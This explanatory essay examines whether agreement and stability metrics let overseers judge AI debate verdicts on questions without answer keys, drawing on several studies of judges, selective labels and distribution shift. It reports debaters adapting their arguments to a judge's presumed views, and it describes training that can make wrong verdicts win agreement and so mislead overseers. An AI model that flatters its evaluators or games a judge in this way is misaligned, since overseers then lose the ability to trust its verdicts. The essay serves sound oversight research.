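**A correct answer must exist.** The quantities a, h and w have no meaning without one, but judges may still agree and the formula still gives a number. *Peerify* (2026), a test set of claims from peer reviews, compares automated labels with the consensus of human annotators. The two matched on 90.5% of 158 objective claims and 90.1% of 142 subjective ones. Because the comparison was with consensus, it doesn't show whether the labels on subjective claims were true. Since agreement was almost equally high on both kinds of claim, an overseer can't use a high agreement rate to tell whether a question has a correct answer.

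**Base accuracy.** An overseer can estimate this without a key if h and w haven't changed. The share of verdicts with high agreement is a × h + (1 − a) × w, so

a = (share with high agreement − w) / (h − w)

In the example with 85% base accuracy, 81% of verdicts have high agreement. If only 60% of verdicts on the uncheckable questions have high agreement, the estimated base accuracy there is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. But this estimate assumes that the rates of 0.9 and 0.3 still hold, and the overseer can't measure them on those questions. Without them, the overseer can only use disagreement to set limits on the base accuracy, and these are usually wide.

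**Shared errors.** If the share of wrong verdicts that have high agreement doubles from 30% to 60%, a high-agreement verdict is right 89% of the time when base accuracy is 85%, and 60% of the time when it is 50%. This share does vary. Zhang and colleagues found that between 48% and 83% of errors passed their consistency test, depending on the question set, and the relationship Ding measured also varied in strength from model to model. An overseer can at least check whether the new judges or debaters come from models that are more similar to each other than the old ones were.

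Judges must have comparable evidence on questions with and without known answers. In the debates about hidden stories, a program verified the debaters' quotations. Nobody can verify a prediction about next year's economy this way, and Khan and colleagues found that judges did worst when they had only arguments to go on. An experimenter can rerun the checkable debates without verified quotations and measure how much h and w change. If they change a lot, the original fit is wrong for questions without a trusted source.

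**No optimisation.** If developers train debaters to produce arguments that judges agree about, the training can remove disagreement without removing errors. If the base accuracy stays at 85% and w rises from 30% to 90%, the share of verdicts with high agreement rises from 81% to 90%. An overseer who still uses the old rates would calculate a base accuracy of (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 100%. Similarly, the drugs in the CAST trial suppressed irregular heartbeats without improving survival.

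### Why checkable questions are not a random sample

Whatever makes a question checkable usually also affects how well people and AI models answer it. Uncheckable questions therefore usually differ from checkable ones in more than the lack of an answer key, which makes these conditions harder to accept.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that verifiable tasks give the most direct training feedback, because a program can check the answer or run the code, but that many tasks that matter in practice have no such check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that a model can practise a verifiable task by making many attempts and getting an automatic reward for each, while skill at other tasks has to come from generalisation or imitation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, expects AI to become much smarter at verifiable tasks for this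 reason. People need feedback too, and *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) concludes that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

The answer key that lets an experimenter score a judge today probably also helped developers, teachers and researchers find and correct errors earlier. Suppose judges are wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions. Half of these errors are mistakes that all the judges make, which always have high agreement, and half are scattered mistakes, which never do. Right verdicts have high agreement 90% of the time. On the checkable questions, feedback has corrected 120 of the 150 shared mistakes.

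| | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 82% | 70% |
| Wrong verdicts with high agreement | 17% | 50% |
| High-agreement verdicts that are right | 96% | 81% |

The experimenter would measure 96% and the overseer would get 81%. The size of this gap is a guess, because feedback might correct fewer shared mistakes than assumed here, but there is reason to expect the experimenter's figure to be higher.

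Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. For example, a court that denies someone bail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. The effect on measured accuracy can be large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* describes a hypothetical cancer screening program in which 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and correctly clears 35 of 60 healthy people (58%).

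If patients without biopsies had cancer at the same rates as biopsied patients with the same scan result, there would be about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The scan would then detect 57% of cancers and correctly clear 91% of healthy people. This correction works only if doctors chose patients for biopsy based on the scan alone.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied a case in which doctors knew more than that. Doctors confirm a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart by examining its arteries with a catheter, but they do this for only some patients. Schubert and colleagues trained three AI models on those patients to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, who would go on to have a stent or bypass surgery. The models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770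 among patients who had the catheter test. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for predicting major heart problems in the next 30 days were only 0.381 to 0.478. Part of the difference may come from the change of outcome, which was needed because untested patients have no catheter results. But an AUROC below 0.5 means that the models tended to give higher risk scores to patients who did not have these problems.

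The reversal can arise without any error in the training data. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs, and 100 of them have a disease that the ECG can't show. Doctors notice symptoms or blood results that aren't in the model's input, so they test 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Half of the tested patients are sick, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. A model trained only on tested patients will associate a normal ECG with disease.

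The results depended on what the models learned to predict. Models trained on types of heart attack that show up on an ECG had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. One trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, had an AUROC of 0.310.

Debate questions could have a similar problem. Researchers can put a disputed claim into a test set only after somebody has settled it, usually because decisive evidence turned up. That evidence may also have led experts, and the AI models that learned from them, to agree on the truth. Agreement would then correlate more strongly with accuracy for settled claims than for open ones.

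### Why more checkable questions don't settle it

Collecting more checkable questions can't solve this problem. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled data and unlimited unlabelled examples from the new setting, we can't work out a classifier's accuracy there without an assumption about how the two settings differ.

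Take again the overseer who finds high agreement on 81% of checkable verdicts and 60% of uncheckable ones. Two common assumptions give different answers:

| What stays the same | Base accuracy on the uncheckable questions | High-agreement verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| How often right verdicts and wrong verdicts attract agreement | 50% | 75% |
| How often high-agreement and low-agreement verdicts are right | 75% | 94% |

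Statisticians call the first assumption label shift and the second covariate shift. Both fit everything the overseer can observe. With more uncheckable questions the overseer could measure the 60% more precisely, and with more checkable ones the original rates, but still couldn't tell which row is correct. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that any method that works under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

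Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result and calculate how many labels from the new setting would help. They study classifiers that may return several possible answers. To include the correct answer at least 90% of the time in each of two classes, with 95% confidence, their method needs at least 42 labelled examples of each class. With fewer examples of a class, it can keep its guarantee for that class only by including the class in every set of answers. Halving the error in the method's threshold takes about four times as many labels.

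Some questions can be checked, but only with a lot of work, such as a technical claim that a team of experts could settle in a month. For these, the best remedy is to check a random sample, because checking only the easy ones would bring back the selection problem. When nobody can check any of the answers, there is no way to get labels.

Variation in who does the checking can also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge might grant bail to a person whom another would keep in jail, which reveals some outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden. In AI oversight, two teams with different standards for what counts as checkable might provide similar variation. But a question that no team can check stays unlabeled.

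Another approach uses agreement among experts in place of the missing labels, which assumes much of what an overseer would want to test. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess how accurate people or machines are on the unlabelled cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations that vary how much the experts share a bias. Using expert consistency gave the best results in every case except where the method is known to fail.

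### Fit on some domains and predict the others

The best available test is to treat some checkable domains as if they were uncheckable. Given five domains, such as story questions, programming, mathematics, medical claims and forecasts, an experimenter fits the relationship between the metric and accuracy on four, predicts accuracy on the fifth from the metric alone, and only then checks the prediction against the known answers. Repeating this with each domain left out in turn gives five prediction errors.

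The spread of these errors matters more than their average. Suppose the predictions exceed the actual accuracy by 2, −3, 6, −1 and 11 percentage points. The mean error is 3 points and the standard deviation, s, is 5.6. A rough 95% range for the error on one more domain is

mean error ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of domains and t is 2.78 for five of them. This gives a range from −14 to +20 points. If the fit predicts 80% accuracy in a new domain, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 94%. Thousands of extra questions within the same five domains would hardly narrow the range.

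The formula also treats the new domain as a random draw from the same population as the other five, and the selection argument gives us reason to doubt this. Garg and colleagues raise the same problem with earlier methods that fit a line across several labelled domains. The strength of the correlation varies with the kind of shift, and choosing labelled domains that resemble the new one requires knowing in advance how it will differ. In forecasting, for example, consistency on negated questions was correlated with higher accuracy on questions from prediction websites but lower accuracy on questions from the news. Leaving out the hardest domain, or the one with the weakest evidence, is therefore a better test than leaving out one at random.

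The experimenter should then report a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusion changes as the unmeasurable quantities vary. The example table uses the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that 92.5% of right answers passed the consistency test. The columns cover the range of pass rates they found for wrong answers, and the cells give the chance that a consistent answer is right.

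| Base accuracy | 48% of wrong answers pass | 60% pass | 83% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| 70% | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| 50% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| 30% | 45% | 40% | 32% |

Base accuracy matters most. An overseer who needs answers to be right 80% of the time could use the test if base accuracy is at least 85%, even under the worst assumption about shared errors, but not if base accuracy is 50%.

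In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues varied the testing policy in steps, from choosing patients at random to choosing mainly those with a strong signal in the model's input or with clinical signs that the model couldn't see. At each step, they recalculated performance on the untested patients. A debate experimenter could study selection the same way by hiding the answers to some checkable questions, first at random and then increasingly for the questions where experts took longest to agree.

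### A grid for answers that nobody can grade

In 2021, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, suggested a version of this test to find out whether training a model to answer honestly where people can check also makes it answer honestly where they can't. In his example, a language model has learned to predict text in English and French, and supervisors want it to answer questions about French sentences. With a textbook and a dictionary, they can check its answers about grammar and definitions, but not about tone.

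| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | ? |

The experimenter trains the model on the filled cells, then asks bilingual speakers to grade the last one. The top row separates a lack of information about tone from a failure to report it. The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so if its answers about tone are wrong, the likely problem is a failure to report.

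Christiano recommended using only three to five columns, because the real problem probably involves a few big jumps, from questions people can answer quickly, to ones that need careful thought, to ones where careful people make mistakes that only a very thorough analysis would catch, to ones they never get right. He also preferred to compare two models on the same column, one trained on it and one not, because columns may differ in difficulty.

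He guessed that training on two columns wouldn't be enough to fill the third, but that the middle row would improve the odds. Supervisors who can't judge tone can still reject an answer that is off the subject or contradicts the literal meaning. If they add enough checks, telling the truth may become the easiest way to pass them all. But a model may also learn to give coherent answers that are often wrong, which would make the remaining errors harder to notice.

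A similar grid would work for debate verdicts, with a column for each kind of question. The top row would hold the label-free metric, which the experimenter can always compute, and the bottom row would hold the judge's accuracy. The French example may be too easy, as Christiano noted, because honest explanations of French are common in the text that language models learn from. Correct verdicts on open policy questions are not common in that text.

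### When the strongest pattern isn't the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that try to get true answers out of a model when people can't provide labels. Some methods use no labels. One of them looks for a direction in the model's internal activations along which a statement and its opposite get confident, opposite scores. Others train on easy questions with known answers, with the aim of generalising to hard ones. The researchers built test sets with three features that they expect in real use and that earlier tests often lacked. No method did reliably well on any of them.

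**Misleading salient features.** The models had to choose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Left and right are consistent opposites, as true and false are, so checking for consistency can't distinguish political leaning from truth.

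**Imbalanced data.** Real datasets may contain very few errors. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method trained on those examples reached an AUROC above 0.75 for telling safe commands from malicious ones. But two methods did at least as well when trained only on incorrect mathematics solutions as when trained on a balanced set.

**Impossible questions.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no correct answer. A good method would score the solutions as clearly true or clearly false and the political claims near the middle, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. For every method that worked without labels for the task, less than 60% of the variation came from the mathematics, even though some methods had AUROCs above 0.8 on it. The methods were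 about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics, so an overseer couldn't use their confidence to find the questions without a correct answer.

Combining several label-free predictors, or mixing label-free methods with easy labelled examples, helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people who need these methods have no labels to check against. Their evidence is limited to two models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, which answered without reasoning first, and they consider some of their mixtures unrealistic. They tested methods for reading a model's own judgement and did not test verdicts on debates.

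### The case for expecting some transfer

There is also some evidence that relationships carry over. The impossibility results rule out only a method that works for every kind of shift, and real shifts may be milder than the worst case. Garg and colleagues themselves propose a simple method. If a classifier is right on 80% of labelled examples, they find the confidence level that 80% of those examples exceed. If 65% of new, unlabelled examples exceed that level, they estimate that the classifier is right on 65% of them. Across vision and language data sets with several kinds of shift, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. An experimenter could try the same method with agreement in place of confidence.

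A classifier trained on easy questions can also work on very different ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, using simple statements that compare two numbers. It told safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87, better than any of the methods that learned from imbalanced examples of the commands themselves. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.67. This fits the optimists' hope that larger models generalise better, though two models can't establish a trend.

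An overseer may also need only part of the relationship to carry over. Deciding which verdicts to review first requires only that right verdicts attract agreement more often than wrong ones, whatever the base accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this held by a wide margin on every question set except the calculations. The size of panels' shared errors was also fairly stable in Kohli's tests. The condition can fail when the systems have learned to exploit the judges, because wrong verdicts may then attract as much agreement as right ones, or more.

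### Errors that nobody can see

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this is likely to happen in safety research done by AI agents. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute assume that the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Agents that learn from human approval on such tasks will also learn the flaws in human judgment, and the errors left in their work will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

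The errors are also likely to be correlated, because the agents share weights, training data and methods, and the reviewers share biases. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that the whole body of evidence is worthless, even though the papers agree.

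Scientists normally discover such errors later, when an experiment fails or a technology doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because the discovery might come only after somebody has released a dangerous system. They also reject the suggestion that training on ever more verifiable tasks will generalise to fuzzy ones. Models' ability to write well doesn't show this, they argue, because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on it directly. In their view, researchers can't measure generalisation directly unless they can evaluate the true task.

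In their account, researchers could move forward either by understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or by improving oversight until they can grade the true task, perhaps by splitting it into easier parts. Debate is a candidate for the second approach, but some parts will still need judgement, and existing protocols don't handle correlated uncertainty when they recombine the parts.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on two kinds of task with known answers. One is work that an expert can check easily and a novice can't, as in sandwiching. The other is research that people completed after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have seen the result. Both are closer than school mathematics to the questions they worry about, and an experimenter could use both as held-out domains for a metric fitted elsewhere. Neither fully avoids the selection problem, because experts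 learned to check the first kind through earlier feedback and the second includes only research that people managed to finish.

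## Moral, policy and strategic questions

If an experimenter tests a metric on held-out domains, those domains should be as close as possible to the questions the overseer cares about. Each kind of uncheckable question has different neighbours:

| Question | Nearest checkable questions | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Dilemmas with one option that nearly everyone rejects | Dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree |
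| Policy | Disputed factual claims that scientists have settled, and forecasts that resolve | The effect of the policy nobody adopted, and how to weigh the effects |
| Strategic | Games in which a computer can score every possible move | The option not taken, and whether the goal was the right one |

### Debates on moral dilemmas

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran the debate protocol on questions that have no answer key. They started with 300 questions. MoralChoice supplied 200 short dilemmas that are either clear-cut (low ambiguity) or hard (high ambiguity). Another 50 questions came from MoCa, a set of stories from cognitive science papers, and the other 50 were contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and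 GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

Before the debates, the researchers asked each debater five times for its own view on each question and recorded the most common answer. Then they reworded the question and asked again. They discarded every question on which any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145.

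In the simultaneous debates, both models wrote their speeches at the same time, each model argued both sides, and the judge read the speeches in both orders. In the sequential debates, the second debater saw the first one's speech before replying. In place of accuracy, Carro and colleagues reported win rates and Elo ratings:

| Debater | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 111 | 108 |
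| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | −35 | −60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88 | −54 |

The format hardly affected the top two ratings but reversed the order of the bottom two, so an overseer choosing between GPT-4o and Gemini by win rate would pick a different model under each format.

In sequential debates, the judge picked the second speaker far more often than chance would explain in five of the six model pairings. Each pair held 290 debates, so a judge with no preference for either position would have picked the second speaker about 145 times. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because the second speaker can respond to the first speaker's speech. But the first speaker never gets to answer the last speech, so any objections in it go unanswered.

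All four models also had higher ratings when they argued for the view they had given beforehand, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, where lying means arguing for something you believe is false. But that claim was meant to help judges find the truth, and a model can sincerely believe something false. A simpler explanation is also possible, because nobody recorded the judge's own view before the debates. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shares most of the debaters' moral views, a model that argues for its own view is also arguing for what the judge already thinks.

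The judge's consistency fits that explanation. In simultaneous debates, it picked its most common answer to a question in 84.5% of its 24 verdicts, whoever argued for it and in whichever order. The figures were 85.9% over 12 verdicts in sequential debates and 77.7% over eight in consultancy. A judge that flipped a coin would score 58% over 24 verdicts, 61% over 12 and 64% over eight, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance. In consultancy, a judge that always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%, since each model argued for both answers. So the judge often held to an answer against a consultant's arguments.

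Two of the study's measures, win rate and rated quality, also conflict. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater wrote for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's view clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, but those arguments lost more debates. On questions with known answers, an experimenter could check the two measures against the truth. The study's questions can't be checked this way, so an overseer who wanted to reward good arguments would have to choose between the measures without knowing which one favors true answers.

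Finally, debaters adapted to the judge. Before sequential debates and consultancies, the researchers let a model choose which side to defend, then described a judge with opposing views. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, would be told that the judge believed in vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would presumably prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. If two AI advisers both know an official's politics, they may give the same recommendation for that reason alone. An overseer who then counted their agreement as evidence for the recommendation would be mistaken, because it would only reflect the advisers' beliefs about the official.

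### What a paraphrase filter does to the sample

The filter removed 52% of the questions, but we can't infer from this how unreliable each model was. The models' average rate of inconsistency could be anywhere from about 13%, if no two were inconsistent on the same question, to 52%, if all four were inconsistent on the same ones.

Repeating a question without rewording it exposed much less instability. Carro and colleagues measured the variation in repeated answers as entropy, which was at most 1.10 in this experiment and is zero when all the answers match. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021. Carro and colleagues don't say whether these averages cover all 300 questions or only the 145 that passed the filter, so the comparison with the filter is rough. Still, a test that only repeated the question would probably have made nearly all of these models' moral views look stable.

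A filter like this also changes the mix of questions. Suppose half of the 300 dilemmas are clear and half are hard, and each model answers consistently on 95% of the clear ones and 70% of the hard ones. If consistency is independent across models, all four are consistent on 0.95⁴ = 81% of the clear dilemmas and 0.7⁴ = 24% of the hard ones, so clear dilemmas would make up 77% of the filtered sample. These figures are invented, but any rule that discards questions on which models are inconsistent will shift the sample toward clear dilemmas.

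Discarding dilemmas on which the models had no settled view selects for the same property that label-free metrics measure. If the judge resembles the debaters, its verdicts on the remaining questions will look more stable than its verdicts on moral questions in general. The discarded dilemmas may also be the ones where debate would help most. An experimenter could run debates on them too and report the two groups separately.

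### Clear dilemmas as a partial answer key

Some of the dilemmas have an answer that almost nobody disputes. In one, you see someone struggling to reach the top shelf in a shop and must decide whether to joke about their height to make your friends laugh. In another, you are a personal trainer deciding whether to exaggerate your certifications when a client asks about them.

An experimenter could treat the widely rejected option as the wrong answer, assign one debater to defend it, and measure the judge's accuracy by counting how often it accepts that option. The experimenter could then fit agreement, stability, swap invariance and win rate against accuracy to see whether a judge that changes its verdict after a swap is also easier to persuade to approve a lie about certifications.

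An answer key based on human consensus has three problems. First, AI models learned the usual answers from text that people wrote, so most judges would score near 100%, leaving almost no differences for a metric to rank. Second, agreement among judges that learned from people would predict the consensus almost by construction. Third, the consensus can be wrong. In societies where most people accepted slavery, such a key would have marked critics of slavery as mistaken.

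A clear dilemma also gives the judge little to weigh. A harder case is a doctor who learns that a patient's insurance won't pay for a life-saving operation and has to decide whether to go ahead and pay for the supplies. A judge who never approves a pointless insult may still be poor at deciding how much someone is obliged to give up to save a stranger's life. The selection problem is therefore severe when a metric is fitted on clear cases and applied to hard ones, since people can label the clear cases only because they agree about them.

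Nobody appears to have tried even this limited test on debates. Carro and colleagues included low-ambiguity dilemmas but did not score the judge on them. The group's 2026 experiments with known answers used scientific and technological facts.

### What agreement means without a key

Whether agreement among judges is evidence of accuracy on a moral question depends on what would make an answer right. Philosophers disagree about this. An overseer has to know which conclusions depend on that question, but doesn't have to settle it.

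| What makes a moral answer right | Two judges disagree | One judge changes its verdict on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks | At least one is wrong | At least one verdict is wrong |
| What the judge would endorse after full reflection | Both may be right | At least one verdict is wrong, unless the judge would remain torn |
| Nothing | Neither is wrong | Neither verdict is wrong |

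If there are moral facts, disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be, just as it does on questions about stories, but agreement alone doesn't show that they are right. In the dilemmas that Carro and colleagues used, all four models, which came from three companies, consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the right answer in some of those cases is to keep the promise, all four models are wrong. An experimenter can estimate how often judges share errors on factual questions, but has nothing to estimate this from on moral ones. Judges may also share moral errors more than factual ones, because no failed experiment or lost game has ever corrected the moral ones.

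Irving and Askell suggest a definition based on reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would endorse after reflection. By that standard, two judges who value loyalty differently may reach different verdicts and both be right, so agreement between judges measures how similar their values are. Each judge's verdicts should still be consistent, so changing a verdict when the same question is repeated unchanged counts against the judge. Changing it after a new argument does not necessarily count against the judge, because reflection partly consists of changing one's mind for good reasons. Rewarding judges for keeping their initial view would therefore discourage reflection.

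An advantage of this reading is that an experimenter can check part of it. The experimenter can record a person's verdict after a debate, give them several weeks, more facts and the best arguments on both sides, and then ask again. The later verdict can serve as a rough answer key for the earlier one, and the experimenter can test whether the verdicts that stayed the same were the ones with high stability or high agreement at the start. The key is imperfect because people may keep their first answer out of stubbornness or because they remember it, and because several weeks are far short of unlimited time and knowledge.

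If neither exists, there is no accuracy for agreement to predict, but agreement may still be useful. A high agreement rate shows that a decision will be acceptable to the kinds of people or models on the panel, and stability shows that people can predict how the judge will decide the next case. A court's consistency matters for the same reasons, even when the law leaves a case open.

Swap invariance matters under all three readings. Nobody thinks the order in which a judge reads two finished speeches affects whether a doctor should operate, so a verdict that depends on the order treats one side unfairly. Only changes beyond those that occur when the judge rereads the speeches in the same order count as unfair, because an undecided judge will reverse half of its verdicts after a swap without favouring either position. Passing the test shows only that order made no difference, so a judge who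 always sides with the more powerful party would pass.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers also fail the test. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, 2012) compared them with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged pairs or small groups of hypothetical cases, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. The researchers varied which case came first. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and it also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

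Answering too quickly does not seem to explain the effect. In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they specialised in the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

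This makes expert verdicts a weaker answer key for moral questions. If the order of the cases changes the experts' answers, part of the disagreement between an AI judge and the experts comes from the key rather than from the judge's errors. Experimenters who use expert verdicts should collect them in every order and leave out questions where order changes the majority verdict, though this filter again favours easy questions. The finding also shows that people's reports of having a stable view are poor evidence that the view is stable. But the two studies tested only a few well-known types of case, and philosophers' judgements could still be better than other people's in other ways.

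### Separating facts from values in a policy question

A policy question usually mixes claims that somebody could check with a choice about what matters. With a proposal to cut fuel taxes this winter, the factual questions are how much pump prices would fall, how much revenue the government would lose, and how much more people would drive. How much a cheaper journey to work is worth compared with a smaller health budget is a value judgment.

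If judges give only a final verdict, their agreement doesn't show whether they agree on the facts, the values or both. Suppose two judges support a fuel tax cut. One expects prices to fall by 10 cents a litre and thinks this outweighs the cost. The other expects a fall of only 2 cents but thinks even that is enough because they care so much about poor commuters. At least one of them is wrong about the price. Two judges who expect the same fall may reach opposite verdicts without either making a factual error.

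An overseer can ask judges for the factual and value parts separately. Judges first estimate each effect, then say how much it matters, and the verdict follows from both. For the factual part, the overseer can interpret label-free metrics using a relationship fitted on resolved forecasts or settled factual claims. For the value part, agreement has the three possible meanings above.

Splitting the question also lets the overseer measure how often a verdict rests on a false factual premise, without needing an answer key for values. If judges get the direction of a price change wrong on 20% of resolved questions of the same kind, about 20% of verdicts that depend on such a claim have a false premise. This rate doesn't show how many verdicts are wrong, because a verdict can be right despite a false premise or wrong even when all the facts are right.

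Even the factual part can't be settled completely, because nobody sees what the price would have been without the tax cut. Economists estimate that price from comparisons, such as with a neighbouring country that kept its tax, and they sometimes disagree. For forecasts about policies that nobody adopts, organisers can use methods such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching one another's forecasts.

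### Disputed claims with settled answers

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is the existing debate experiment closest to a policy question. It uses 121 claims about COVID-19, including that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones and that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. Governments had to take a position on such claims, and scientific papers now supply the answers. The researchers used GPT-4o and then a manual check to pick claims that were plausible either way and didn't depend on the date.

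Researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, then gave a final verdict. The advisers could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancies.

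Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Consultancy lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream views from 63.4% to 56.0%. Sceptical judges improved after both protocols, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them could be due to chance.

The comparison is not quite fair to consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Better and more practised judges may account for some of the difference, although judges were almost equally accurate in both settings before they heard any arguments.

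Win rate would have misled an overseer here, as it does in other consultancies. From the published figures, consultants persuaded judges of about 84% of true answers and 63% of false ones, so they won about 73% of the time overall, while the judges were right 60% of the time. The judges' confidence was misleading too. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

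The study did not ask judges for repeat verdicts on the same transcript, so it contains no direct measure of stability. The closest thing is how often judges changed their answer between the start and the end of a session, which an overseer can count without a key:

| Judges and protocol | Changed their answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 24.1% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical, debate | 28.2% | 69.0% |
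| Sceptical, consultancy | 34.8% | 64.3% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 38.3% | 56.0% |

Across the four groups, the less often a group changed its answers, the more often it was right. This is suggestive, but there are only four groups, from two protocols. The pattern also can't hold in general, because a judge who ignored the debate completely would never change an answer and would be right about 63% of the time, less often than either debate group.

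### Agreement between human and AI judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also reports agreement alongside accuracy, which is rarer. The researchers gave AI judges the same claims, with the same kinds of debate or consultancy. Some of these judges were plain GPT-4o, and others were GPT-4o with a persona, a description of one of the human judges that included age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

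After debates, the plain AI judge agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of the claims. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time and the AI judge 69.8%. Because there are only two answers, these three numbers determine how often both were right:

both right = (human accuracy + AI accuracy + agreement − 1) / 2

If all three figures cover the same sessions, the human and the AI judge were both right in 53.9% of them and both wrong in 14.0%, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. The human was right 79% of the time when the AI judge agreed and about half the time when it disagreed. Agreement identifies the humans' correct verdicts with an AUROC of 0.65, about the same as in Kohli's and Zhang and colleagues' tests, but here the verdicts come from debates.

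The persona made the AI judge more accurate but slightly less like the humans. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, and it agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time. An overseer who chose between the two AI judges by their agreement with people would have narrowly chosen the less accurate one. By the same calculation, however, verdicts were right 86% or 87% of the time when the human and the persona judge agreed. As one would expect, agreement with a more accurate second judge is stronger evidence that a verdict is right, even if the two judges agree less often.

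Ranking the protocols by human–AI agreement was just as sensitive to the choice of AI judge. With the plain judge, agreement was 52.2% in consultancy and 67.9% in debate, which correctly ranks debate higher. With the persona, the figures were 64.7% and 66.1%, too close to tell the protocols apart, although the humans were 10 points more accurate after debate.

The evidence on order is thinner. In further tests, whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first affected GPT-4o's judgments more than those of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The two were about equally accurate after debates (69.8% and 70.7%), so the judge less affected by order was not clearly better. A comparison of only two models can't settle whether swap invariance ranks judges by accuracy.

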